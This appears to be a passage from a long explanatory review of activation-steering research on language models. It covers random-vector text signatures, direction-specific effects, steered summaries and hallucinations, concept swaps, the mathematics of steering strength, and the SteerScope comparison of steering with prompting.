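| Model | ELI5, whole text | ELI5, single token | News, whole text | News, single token |
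|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.3 | 72.0 | 83.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.5 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1 | 94.0 | 99.1 | 90.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | 94.6 |

The smaller models' lower scores don't necessarily mean that steering changed their text less. Each model read back its own text, and a small model may be worse at reading. The researchers also chose the strength and sparsity using the 8-billion-parameter Llama, then used the same settings for the other models.

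### How much wording has to change

A score of 99.1 means that the two copies wrote detectably different text, but the difference could still be small. Suppose one copy uses "but" rather than "however" 55% of the time, and the other does so 45% of the time. Someone who knew this and saw one such choice would identify the copy correctly 55% of the time. With 100 independent choices they would be right about 84% of the time, and with 400 about 98%. Many slight differences in word choice can therefore make a long text easy to attribute, even if no single sentence looks unusual. Ardoin and colleagues found no obvious oddities in the steered text, and they write that its subtler differences in meaning remain unclear.

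Accuracy also depended on token position. It was close to chance at the earliest tokens and rose later in the text until it approached the accuracy of the majority vote. This differs from Sinii and colleagues' experiment, where one vector worked mainly by making "To" the first word. If the two copies had differed only in their opening word, the classifier could have separated them from the first token.

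However, the rise doesn't show that every later sentence changed. The activations at each token also reflect the text before it, so a distinctive phrase at token 50 could help the classifier at tokens 51 to 512. The experiment is good evidence that the difference extends beyond the opening words, but it can't show how many words changed or where.

The signature also seems stronger in some replies than in others. For Llama-3.2-1B, about 72% of the single-token predictions on ELI5 were correct. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 tokens would almost never be wrong. But about 15% of whole texts were misclassified, so the errors must cluster in particular replies.

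Part of the signature was the same on different kinds of prompt. A classifier trained to recognize the two vectors' effects using only Llama-3.1-8B's answers to ELI5 questions still had a whole-text F1 of 84 on the same model's news articles. It was close to chance on text from Ministral-3-8B, a model from another family.

### Quality and knowledge

To check whether steering had damaged the text, the researchers used a separate model that estimates the probability that a text is of low, medium or high quality. They combined these into a score:

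quality = 0 × p(low) + 0.5 × p(medium) + 1 × p(high)

They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, in the version that provides five worked examples. The table shows each result without and with steering.

| Model | Quality on ELI5 | Quality on news | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 75.1% → 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 → 0.75 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 67.0% → 66.3% |
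| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.70 → 0.72 | 58.8% → 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 45.4% → 45.4% |

Ardoin and colleagues report an average change in quality of −0.9% on ELI5 and describe the damage as negligible, but this average combines a clear rise for Llama-3.1-8B with a clear fall for another model. The quality model gives lower scores to text with certain kinds of formatting, as the researchers acknowledge, so the rise might only mean that steering changed the layout of Llama's answers.

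Both steered copies used a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words, so the penalty can't explain how the classifier told them apart. But if the unsteered models did not use it, some of the differences in quality could come from the penalty instead of the vector.

Ministral, whose copies were the easiest to tell apart, lost more than four points on MMLU, so its vectors did more than change the wording. The vectors came closer to changing only the wording in the Llama models, which lost less than one point and still produced texts that were easy to attribute. But MMLU measures only whether a model picks the right answer. The vectors might also have made the replies more formal or more hesitant, and neither check would have shown it.

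The researchers also compared sparse vectors with dense ones, which change every number in the residual stream. They used a harder task, telling steered text from unsteered text, and varied the strength of both kinds of vector. At the same detection accuracy, sparse vectors reduced text quality less. A change to 12 numbers can still spread to the rest of the residual stream, because the next layer combines them all.

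### Does the signature survive rewording?

If a vector changed only the choice between synonyms, rewording the text should remove most of the signature. Ardoin and colleagues tested this with DIPPER, a language model that rewrites several sentences at a time and can also reorder them.

Their main test measured how well a classifier could still separate the reworded text from human text. Accuracy remained high, especially on the news articles, but this is weak evidence that the steering vector's signature survived, because text from an unsteered model is also easy to recognise. In another of their experiments, a classifier that used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B compared the model's own unsteered news summaries with journalists' summaries. Given one of each, it scored the model's summary as more machine-like about 99% of the time.

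The researchers also reworded only the machine-written text in the main test, so the classifier may have picked up DIPPER's style. In an appendix, they reworded the human text too, and accuracy fell. They think rewording human text with a language model makes it look machine-written to the classifier. The drop suggests that part of the classifier's accuracy in the main test did not come from the vector's effects.

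A smaller comparison provides better evidence because the task is to identify which of two steered copies wrote a text. The researchers also used a second method, which needs no trained classifier. They measured the cosine similarity between each steering vector and the unsteered model's activations as it read the text, then chose the vector with the higher similarity. The figures are percentages of correct attributions.

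| Method | Original text | Reworded text |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, whole text | 99.1 | 89.3 |
| Classifier, single token | 90.5 | 80.0 |
| Cosine similarity, whole text | 84.6 | 77.8 |
| Cosine similarity, single token | 62.9 | 58.6 |

Rewording raised errors on whole texts from about 1% to about 11%, so it removed some of the signature but left most texts identifiable. The appendix shows the same pattern in the similarity itself, which was lower after rewording but still grew over the course of a text.

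The similarity method's success is surprising because the vectors were random and the model reading the text was unsteered. Text written while the model was steered with a particular vector moved the reading model's activations slightly in that vector's direction, so the wording seems to carry some information about the vector.

Ardoin and colleagues hypothesize that a random vector can leave the content almost unchanged because it is nearly at right angles to the directions that carry meaning. The rewording result counts somewhat against this. DIPPER is meant to change the words while preserving meaning, so what survived the rewording may include differences in content, such as which details a news story mentions. A six-word prompt leaves plenty of room for such differences. But DIPPER also keeps some of the original words, which could explain the result instead, and the experiment doesn't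 separate the two explanations.

### Equal-size vectors on a word task

The Berlin experiment shows that random vectors can change text, but not whether they can have the same effect as a vector built for a purpose. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) of Stanford University tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using tasks with one correct answer.

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B ten English words with their Spanish translations and asked it to translate another. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the same kind of prompt for changing present-tense verbs to the past tense. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The shuffled prompt contains the same words as the correct one but no longer demonstrates the task. Steering was supposed to restore the right answer.

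To build a vector for each task, they found the attention heads (the separate parts of an attention block) that did most to restore the answer, and averaged their outputs over 45 correct prompts. They added the vector once, at the last token of the shuffled prompt. For each of 64 test prompts they calculated

margin = ln p(correct answer) − ln p(alternative answer)

where the alternative is another word from the same set of answers. Since margins depend on the model and the task, the researchers divided the average gain by a reference gain:

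normalised effect = average gain from the vector / average gain from the reference

The reference intervention replaced the activations at the last token with those from the correct prompt, at the steered layer and every later layer. This made the model favour the correct answer on all 64 prompts. A normalised effect of 0 means no improvement on average, 1 means as much improvement as the reference, and a negative value means a shift towards the wrong answer.

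The reference raised the margin by 2.64 in Llama, which multiplied the odds of the correct answer against the alternative by about 14. Llama's steering vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, so it multiplied those odds by about 9.

The researchers then compared each vector with four others of the same length:

| Direction | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Vector built for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
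| Difference between the correct and shuffled prompts' activations | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average of such differences over other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Vector built for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Only the vector built for the task helped much in Llama, but in Qwen three other directions did at least as well. Two of these came from the same task, so it isn't surprising that they helped. The third is more informative because it was built for a different task and had no evident connection with the past tense. It scored higher than the intended vector, but the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.505 to 0.841 against 0.384 to 0.720), so the difference may be due to chance.

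Both vectors might have acted on something the two tasks share, such as a general preference for correct answers. The researchers tested this by swapping the answer labels. The steering effect did not follow the new labels in either model, which counts against a general signal for correctness.

The random vectors also changed the odds of the correct answer, roughly doubling them for Qwen and cutting them by more than half for Llama. Both 95% intervals excluded zero.

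Qwen and Llama had different tasks, so the contrast between them might come from the task instead of the model. The push was also larger in Qwen, whose vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations on correct and shuffled prompts. Llama's was 26 times as long. Perhaps several directions worked in Qwen because the push was so large. When the researchers shortened the task vectors to the length of the typical difference, the effects nearly disappeared, falling to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama.

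### What it means for an effect to be direction-specific

An effect is direction-specific if a vector produces it and other vectors of the same length do not. By this test, the improvement in Spanish translation was specific to the task vector among the directions tried, but the improvement in the past tense was not. The same vector can have both kinds of effect. For example, it might be the only vector of its length that makes a model flattering, while almost any vector of that length would make the model's sentences clumsier.

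A change in style can depend on a steering vector's direction even if that direction doesn't represent the style. In Berlin, a classifier could tell apart the text of two model copies steered with random vectors. If the vectors had only disturbed the model in some general way, both copies would have written the same kind of altered text, and the classifier could not have told them apart. Each vector must therefore have had its own effect on the wording, although none had an intended meaning.

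The effect of random vectors on behaviour varies a good deal between experiments. Ong and colleagues found a shift of only about 0.007 in judged scores, and Xu found practically none. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. The method had little or no steering effect in five of six models when the plane was defined by two random directions.

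In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, by contrast, a random direction lowered a measure of social events in stories by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. At the first strength, steering towards social events raised the measure by 23.7 points compared with the random direction and 17.1 compared with no steering. Steering away from them lowered it by 17.8 and 24.4 points respectively. Steering towards social events therefore looks more effective than steering away from them when the baseline is the random direction, but less effective when the baseline is unsteered text. Reporting both baselines lets readers see how much of a change might come from any push of that size.

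Random directions look harmless in some tests because the random vectors are short. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors of length one to their trait vectors, which kept whatever length the averaging had given them. If the trait vectors were much longer, adding a vector of length one would have had little effect, whatever its direction. Even so, when they tried 50 random directions one at a time, the average difference in classifier scores was above their threshold of 0.2 standard deviations for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

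The number of random vectors also matters, because their effects can differ. Shih and colleagues used one per model. If an intended vector were no different from a random one, it would still have the larger effect in half of comparisons with a single random vector. With 19 random vectors, it would have the largest effect only 5% of the time, so ranking first by effect size would be reasonable evidence that its direction matters.

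## Steered summaries and the difference between new words and new meaning

It is unclear from the Berlin experiment whether random vectors changed only the wording of a text or also its content. This is hard to tell from a news story the model made up, but easier with a summary, which can be checked against its source article. A steered summary that uses different words may have changed only in wording if it still agrees with the article, but its meaning has probably changed too if it contradicts the article.

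### Four properties in thirteen models

The main study of steered summaries is *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025), whose final version appeared in 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Braun and colleagues steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Most settings used 250 source texts.

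The researchers steered topical focus, sentiment, toxicity and readability. They used difference-of-means vectors, usually from 100 pairs of texts, and added them at middle-to-late layers with strengths from −5 to 5. They scored the results automatically. The topic scores count words typical of the topic, sentiment runs from −1 to 1 and toxicity from 0 to 1, and one readability score estimates the US school grade needed to read the text.

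The table shows average scores for the smallest Llama model on news articles. Positive steering strengths push towards the topic, positive sentiment, simpler language or toxicity. The last two columns show scores when the model was prompted for less or more of the same property, without steering.

| Property | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Prompt for less | Prompt for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
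| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| School grade | 14.3 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 15.2 | 10.4 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Steering shifted sentiment a lot in both directions. The topic score nearly doubled at a strength of 2, but the score counts words, so a summary could raise it by repeating topic words without saying more about the topic. The summaries' school grade level fell by more than two grades at a strength of 1, then rose slightly at 2, where the scores also varied about twice as much as without steering.

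Steering toward toxicity hardly raised the toxicity score until the text began to break down, which Braun and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training. Steering away from toxicity couldn't lower the score, which was already zero, but it could still ruin the text. In one example, it turned a summary of household energy costs into vague praise and long runs of the word "and".

### Did the summaries still agree with the articles?

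To check their automatic measures, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate a sample of 250 summaries from 0 to 1. They don't name the property they steered here, but it was almost certainly readability, because simplicity varies with the steering strength.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency | Similarity to human summary | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
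| −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| +1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| +1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| +2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The similarity column shows BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two texts. The last column shows the share of a text's adjacent word pairs that are distinct, so it falls when the text repeats itself.

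At a strength of −1, simplicity fell from 0.80 to 0.17, but faithfulness fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. The summaries used much more complex language but were still mostly consistent with the source. Fluency and faithfulness began to fall clearly between strengths of 1 and 1.5 in either direction.

Similarity to the human summary fell from 0.60 to 0.54 at both −1 and +1, although faithfulness barely changed at +1. A summary can therefore become less similar to the human one without becoming less accurate. The human writers weren't asked for unusually simple or complex language, so a summary in either style may resemble theirs less. Some of the extra repetition may also result from the intended simplification, since Braun and colleagues note that simpler language uses a smaller vocabulary.

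The steering strength at which quality fell depended on the property being steered. For sentiment steering in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, word overlap with the human summaries (measured by ROUGE) and BERTScore stayed roughly constant at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. For toxicity steering in the same model, both scores fell substantially at strengths above 1.

### Contradictions that the similarity scores missed

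The researchers also had people check 25 news summaries per setting for hallucinations, defined as contradictions of the source. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, they found four without steering, ten with sentiment steering at −1.5 and nine at +1.5, and seven and five with readability steering. For the 8-billion-parameter model, sentiment steering raised the number from one to three and four.

Those last figures were measured at steering strengths where the larger model's overlap and similarity scores had not yet fallen. Both scores can stay high despite a contradiction, as in the earlier example of the reversed claim about cost.

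Braun and colleagues conclude that sentiment steering causes more hallucinations than readability steering, because describing bad news positively may require inventing facts. This is plausible, but the sample is small. If each count is the number of summaries containing hallucinations, even the largest increase, from four to ten out of 25, has a p-value of about 0.11 in Fisher's exact test.

One published example of such a contradiction comes from summaries of an article about the airline Finnair after the loss of flight MH17. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama's unsteered summary, after criticism on social media, Finnair backtracks on a claim that it didn't fly over Ukraine. With positive sentiment steering at 1.5, the airline wins praise for reassuring passengers and admits, to their great relief, that it "didn't fly over Ukraine airspace". The steered summary presents the retracted claim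 as good news.

Steering can also change a summary's meaning without making it contradict the source. Each news article in the study has two human-written summaries on different topics. For an article about the US debt ceiling, one covers the dispute in Congress and the other covers the country's role in the world economy. Using a topic vector to steer a model from the first topic to the second would change the summary's meaning, but the result might still pass a faithfulness check.

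### Few effects on the other three properties

Steering one property generally left the other three unchanged until the text deteriorated. The exception was steering toxicity, which also made sentiment more negative. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering sentiment left toxicity about the same. Braun and colleagues point out that negative text need not be toxic.

This looks much narrower than the Copenhagen and Singapore results, but the experiments measured different things. Braun and colleagues did not score hedging, ambiguity or the use of examples. They also asked for a fixed number of sentences, from one for a conversation to ten for a scientific paper, and capped the length. That left little room for the more elaborate or terser replies that were the main side effects in Singapore. They drew their conclusion from average scores at each steering strength, without the significance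 tests that the other two groups used to detect small shifts.

### Prompting, steering or both

Prompting the smallest Llama model for positive or negative sentiment had about the same effect as steering it at a strength of 1, and steering at a strength of 2 had a much larger effect. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective. Prompting had almost no effect on text quality at any model size.

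Combining steering with prompting gave the strongest control. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move sentiment by roughly half a point in either direction. With a matching prompt, a strength of 0.5 was enough. At the same strength, the combination damaged quality more than steering alone did, so its advantage comes from working at a lower strength. For a user who wants only a moderate change, a prompt alone seems safer.

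### Steering from one word to a related one

Summaries contain many claims, which makes it hard to trace a change in meaning to particular words. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler case, in which a vector is meant to replace one concept with a related one. For example, a model about to write "treasury" should write "bank" instead.

The researchers built the vectors from lists of clues, as in a word-guessing game. The clues "money, finance, teller, account" point to "bank", and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" point to "treasury". Each vector is again a difference of means, which should cancel what the two words share. They made vectors for 15 target nouns and tested them on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

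The models completed sentences that suggested the target word, the related word or something unconnected with either. GPT-4o then compared the steered and unsteered completions and scored the shift as 0 (none), 1 (partial) or 2 (clear). It was instructed not to give credit merely because the target word appeared once. To earn credit, a completion had to be about the target concept and still read fluently.

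One comparison shows why this rule is needed. For the sentence "The government moved public reserves to the", the unsteered completion was "treasury for safekeeping" and the steered one was "bank for safekeeping". The researchers also tried a cruder vector of the same length, made by subtracting the two words' input embeddings, which produced "bank of the river, away from the rising flood". Counting uses of "bank" would score both steered completions as successes, although only the first is about a financial institution.

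These are the average scores for Llama, along with the average increase in perplexity:

| Sentence suggests | Clue-based vector | Increase in perplexity | Embedding vector | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target word | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| Related word | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| Something else | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

Qwen's clue-based vectors scored slightly lower, at 1.18, 0.61 and 0.17. These averages only set limits on the success rates. An average of 0.66 means that between 33% and 66% of completions shifted at least partially, depending on how many scored 1 and how many scored 2. For unconnected sentences, the range is 9% to 18%.

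The middle row is the best evidence that steering changed the concept. For the first row, the researchers chose sentences that the unsteered model usually completed with the target word, and they give no scores for unsteered completions. The score of 1.28 may therefore partly reflect completions that would have been about the target without steering.

Three human annotators checked 200 of the judge's scores. The judge agreed with their majority 87% of the time on whether any shift had occurred. Since this check counted a partial shift as a success, it doesn't show how well the judge separates partial shifts from clear ones.

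For each target, Wang and colleagues also averaged the vectors for five related words and applied the result to unrelated text. In a sentence about the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, the averaged "bank" vector only changed "real and admit an orthonormal basis" to "real and therefore admit an orthonormal basis", a paraphrase that doesn't mention banking. The "teacher" vector left a sentence about a museum's opening hours unchanged.

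The same method can target behaviours. A clue-based vector for refusal raised the refusal score on harmful requests from 0.46 to 1.66, while a CAA vector raised it to 1.36. On harmless requests, the clue-based vector raised the score from 0.08 to 0.28, and the CAA vector raised it to 0.58. In one case, the CAA-steered model declined to write a bedtime story about a friendly dragon. The way a vector is built may influence how many kinds of prompt it affects, although it is unclear whether the researchers tuned the CAA vector's strength separately.

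### Four combinations of wording and meaning

The two studies include an example of each combination of wording and meaning. Two identical replies to the same prompt can't differ in meaning, so the first row also covers replies that differ by a word or two.

| | Meaning kept | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Few or no words changed** | "real and admit" becomes "real and therefore admit" | "treasury for safekeeping" becomes "bank for safekeeping" |
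| **Many words changed** | A warning of "a global economic disaster" becomes a warning of "a big economic problem" | Finnair retracts a claim under criticism; in the steered version it earns praise for reassuring passengers |

Exact match identifies replies that did not change. Edit distance separates the two rows but not the two columns, because each example in the first row changes only one word. A judge or human reader must compare what the texts claim to tell those two examples apart.

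In the second row, low word overlap with high embedding similarity suggests a paraphrase. When both are low, the meaning has probably changed. The Llama results on contradictions show that meaning can also change when similarity is high, so a reader still has to check the claims against the source and compare them with the unsteered summary in case the topic has shifted.

The warning about the economy comes from a debt-ceiling summary that a 3-billion-parameter Llama wrote with both a vector and a prompt for simple language. The summary written without them warns of disaster "unless a plan is put in place", and the simple version keeps this condition. But when the researchers pushed the same model towards complex language, its summary began by stating that the United States "is precipitating a global economic calamity". They intended to change only the style, but the change turned a conditional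 warning into a statement of fact.

Most of the readability results at strengths up to 1 seem to belong in the bottom left cell, since the style changed a lot and the summaries stayed faithful. Sentiment steering at a strength of 1.5 produced more cases for the bottom right cell, especially in the smallest Llama. The share of summaries in each cell can't be calculated because Braun and colleagues compared steered summaries with human ones and did not measure how many words differed from the unsteered summaries.

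Wang and colleagues' successful word swaps belong in the top right cell, and most of their examples on unrelated text belong in the top left. The boundary between the two depends on how closely one reads. For example, Wang and colleagues count a change from "half empty" to "mostly empty", in a sentence about a railway platform, as a surface paraphrase, although "mostly empty" implies fewer people on the platform.

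## How side effects grow with steering strength

The summaries that Braun and colleagues steered were still fluent at a strength of 1, but many had broken down at 2. Similarly, in other experiments, stronger steering damages the text more but does not always produce more of the targeted behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gives a mathematical explanation.

### A model simple enough to solve

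The researchers analysed a much simplified language model. Each token in its vocabulary belongs to one concept, and each context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after a context from any other concept. The model stores a vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits, so no further layers come between the steering and the output. The model's probabilities match the training data exactly.

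The steering vector v is the usual difference of means, with contexts from the target concept as the positive examples. Adding αv to h changes the logits by αWv. Apart from a constant that is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax, the entry of Wv for token z is

M(z) = mean of ln p(z) over positive contexts − mean of ln p(z) over negative contexts

M is therefore high for tokens that are much more common in the target concept's contexts than elsewhere. The steered probability is

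p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(w)·e^(αM(w))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose a vector targets pessimism, the text so far is "The plan sounds", and M is 0 for "good", 1 for "risky" and 2 for "doomed". With starting probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%, steering has these effects:

| Strength | good | risky | doomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 1 | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| 2 | 8% | 35% | 57% |
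| 3 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 5 | 0% | 3% | 97% |

"Risky" rises and then falls, although it is one of the words the vector favours. The reason is that probabilities must sum to one, so a token gains only if its M is above the average:

rate of change of ln p_α(z) = M(z) − average M

The average M, weighted by the steered probabilities, rises with α because steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M. At α = 1, the average reaches 1, which is the M of "risky". As α increases further, "risky" loses probability to "doomed".

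The paper's first theorem covers the general case. As steering strength increases, each token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except for tokens with the highest or lowest M. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those inside it. Target tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely, and their combined probability approaches 1. The strength at which a token peaks also depends on the context, so a strength that suits one prompt can be too high for another.

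The total probability of words expressing the target concept keeps rising with steering strength, along an S-shaped curve. In the example, "risky" and "doomed" have a combined probability of 43% without steering, 92% at a strength of 2 and almost 100% at 5. Going from 2 to 5 adds only about eight points to that total, while "risky" drops from 35% to 3%. Stronger steering can keep reducing the variety of the wording long after the targeted behaviour has nearly levelled off.

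### The cost in prediction

The researchers measured overall damage by cross-entropy, the natural logarithm of perplexity. For small strengths it increases by

change in cross-entropy ≈ ½α² × average variance of M

which has the same form as the half-variance rule for KL divergence. The cost grows with the square of the strength, but at first the benefit grows only in proportion to it. In the example, a strength of 0.1 raises the share of pessimistic words by about 3 points and cross-entropy by 0.002. A strength of 0.2 raises them by about 6 points and 0.008.

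The researchers conclude that steering necessarily worsens a model's overall performance. They assume the model is perfectly trained, so its probabilities already match the data and any change makes its predictions worse. This includes the intended change, because a model that has become pessimistic predicts ordinary text less well even if nothing else about it has changed. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish side effects from the targeted behaviour. Real models are not perfectly trained, so weak steering could also improve some of their predictions.

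### Very strong steering in real models

Real models behave differently at very high strengths because they normalise the residual stream before computing the logits. As α grows, the steering vector swamps everything else in the residual stream, and the logits approach

W · LN(v)

This expression no longer contains the original activations, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt. Cross-entropy then stops rising because stronger steering hardly changes the output.

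The researchers tested these predictions on eleven models, from a small GPT to ones with several billion parameters, and on twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. They found the predicted rise and fall for most of the tokens they plotted, but a few rose throughout. At a strength of 200, the most probable tokens under the "evil" vectors included "horrifying", "murderous" and "deadly", and those under the "medical" vectors included "cardiovascular" and "patients". The plots cover only tokens that were among the most probable at that strength, so they don't show how the rest of the vocabulary behaved.

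On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off, as predicted. An LLM judged whether each reply contained the concept, and the share that did mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, a full stop or a dash sometimes became the most probable token, and the text degenerated before the concept could appear.

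The simplified model predicts that the tokens with the highest M will take over. This held when the researchers steered the last layer, but generally not when they steered middle layers. The theory therefore explains why words should rise, fall and finally give way to a few others, but it can't predict which words will take over in a typical experiment.

### Twenty-three methods compared with a prompt

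*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) presents SteerScope, a set of tests that provides the largest comparison of how much damage steering causes at useful strengths. The paper compares 19 activation steering methods with two ways of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, using 500 concepts and Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It tests most methods at 14 strengths.

The task was to bring a given concept into replies to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven of the 15 metrics measure side effects, including fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. (The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training examples.) The researchers combined the eleven into one figure:

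composite side effect = (1/11) Σ (unsteered score − steered score) / range

They reverse the sign for metrics such as bias, where a lower score is better. A value of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their range.

As steering strength rose, concept expression and the composite side effect generally both rose. Methods that learn their intervention by training usually balanced the two better than methods that compute it directly from activations, such as difference of means.

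The main prompting baseline was a short instruction that another language model had written for each concept. At every strength where an activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than this baseline, it also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, a trained method that imitates the effect of a prompt at every layer and adjusts its steering from token to token, beat the baseline only on concept expression. At its chosen strength, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points in the larger model and 1.20 in the smaller one, with composite side effects of 0.12 and 0.11 respectively.

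No steering method beat the prompting baseline on both concept prominence and side effects, but prompting isn't better for every purpose. Someone who needs the concept to be as prominent as possible might accept A-PSR's side effects. To test whether the result depended on weighting all eleven metrics equally, the researchers drew a million random sets of weights. In at least 99.8% of draws, no method beat the baseline on both counts. When the weights concentrated on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one, so some methods do better than the prompt on particular measures.

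The composite also measures damage more than breadth. A gain on one metric cancels a loss on another, but the entanglement measure of Siu and colleagues prevents this by squaring the differences. Like the fluency scale, the composite can miss a change of style.

Some weak interventions improved other abilities. In the smaller model, certain vectors slightly raised accuracy on MMLU, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. These gains don't contradict the theorem about cross-entropy, which concerns a perfectly trained model's average cross-entropy over all text.

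### The same strengths in other languages

The researchers chose each method's strength on English prompts, then used the same strength on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The table shows results for the larger Gemma model, averaged over 50 concepts. Each cell lists the English figure first, then the average for the other four languages. Changes are relative to the unsteered model in the same language, on scales from 0 to 2.

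| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 → 1.08 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.03 |
| Simple fixed prompt | 1.45 → 1.46 | 0.51 → 0.70 | −0.03 → −0.12 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 → 1.42 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.14 → 0.20 |
| Random control | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.03 → 0.02 |

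In English, the difference-of-means vector increased concept expression less than half as much as the prompt did and lowered relevance about ten times as much. Most of the experiments described earlier used this type of vector, so the side effects they found may be larger than those of the best current methods.

Prompts can also make replies less relevant. The simple fixed prompt tells the model to include the concept even if the answer then makes no sense. It had almost the same effect on concept expression as A-PSR but reduced relevance more than twice as much. Some loss of relevance probably comes from the task itself, because a reply that brings in an unrelated subject has less room for the original one.

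Changing the language left the intended effect mostly intact but made the side effects worse. This was clearest in the smaller model, where the difference-of-means vector had an almost identical effect on concept expression in both cases (0.31), but its reduction in relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and its reduction in fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Of the 13 methods with a large enough overall effect to compare in that model, including prompting and fine-tuning, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages, and nine reduced fluency more.

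The experiment doesn't establish why. The best strength may differ between languages, as the theory suggests it differs between contexts, so a strength tuned on English could be too high for other languages. The vectors may also retain some trace of the English examples used to make them. In either case, a test in one language can underestimate the side effects in another, even when the targeted behaviour carries over almost perfectly.

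### Coherence across fifty behaviours

An earlier comparison, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), reported a much larger gap between steering and prompting. Bas and Novak steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, manipulation, double spacing and impersonations of Marie Curie. They used difference-of-means vectors at a middle layer. An LLM judge gave the steered replies an average of 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Relevance scores were 44.0 for steered replies and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

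The choice of strength could explain much of this gap. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20. Expression of the targeted trait peaked at a low to moderate strength, while coherence fell steadily as strength increased and approached zero at the highest strengths. They averaged the scores over all trials and did not report a single strength for the comparison with prompting. If half the steered replies scored 88 and the other half 10, the average would be 49, even though a sensible choice of strength would have avoided the low-scoring replies.

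Other figures in the same paper make this explanation less certain. Steered replies averaged 90.8 for expressing personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for the prompted Llama. An average that high seems unlikely if it includes many strengths at which the trait had faded. Personas such as pirates averaged only 67.1 in the comparison with prompting, yet they peaked higher than personality traits in the experiment that varied the strength. The two sets of results probably come from different selections of strengths, so it isn't clear which selection the 49.3 reflects.

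SteerScope's results suggest that a better-chosen strength would considerably narrow the coherence gap between steering and prompting. At the strength that best balanced expression, relevance and fluency, the difference-of-means vector lowered the larger Gemma model's fluency by about 7% of the scale and the smaller one's by 13%. In Bas and Novak's experiment, the coherence gap was about 39% of the scale. But the two studies used different models, tasks and judges, and the Gemma vectors expressed their concepts only weakly. A fair comparison would set steering and prompting to express a trait equally strongly and then score coherence.

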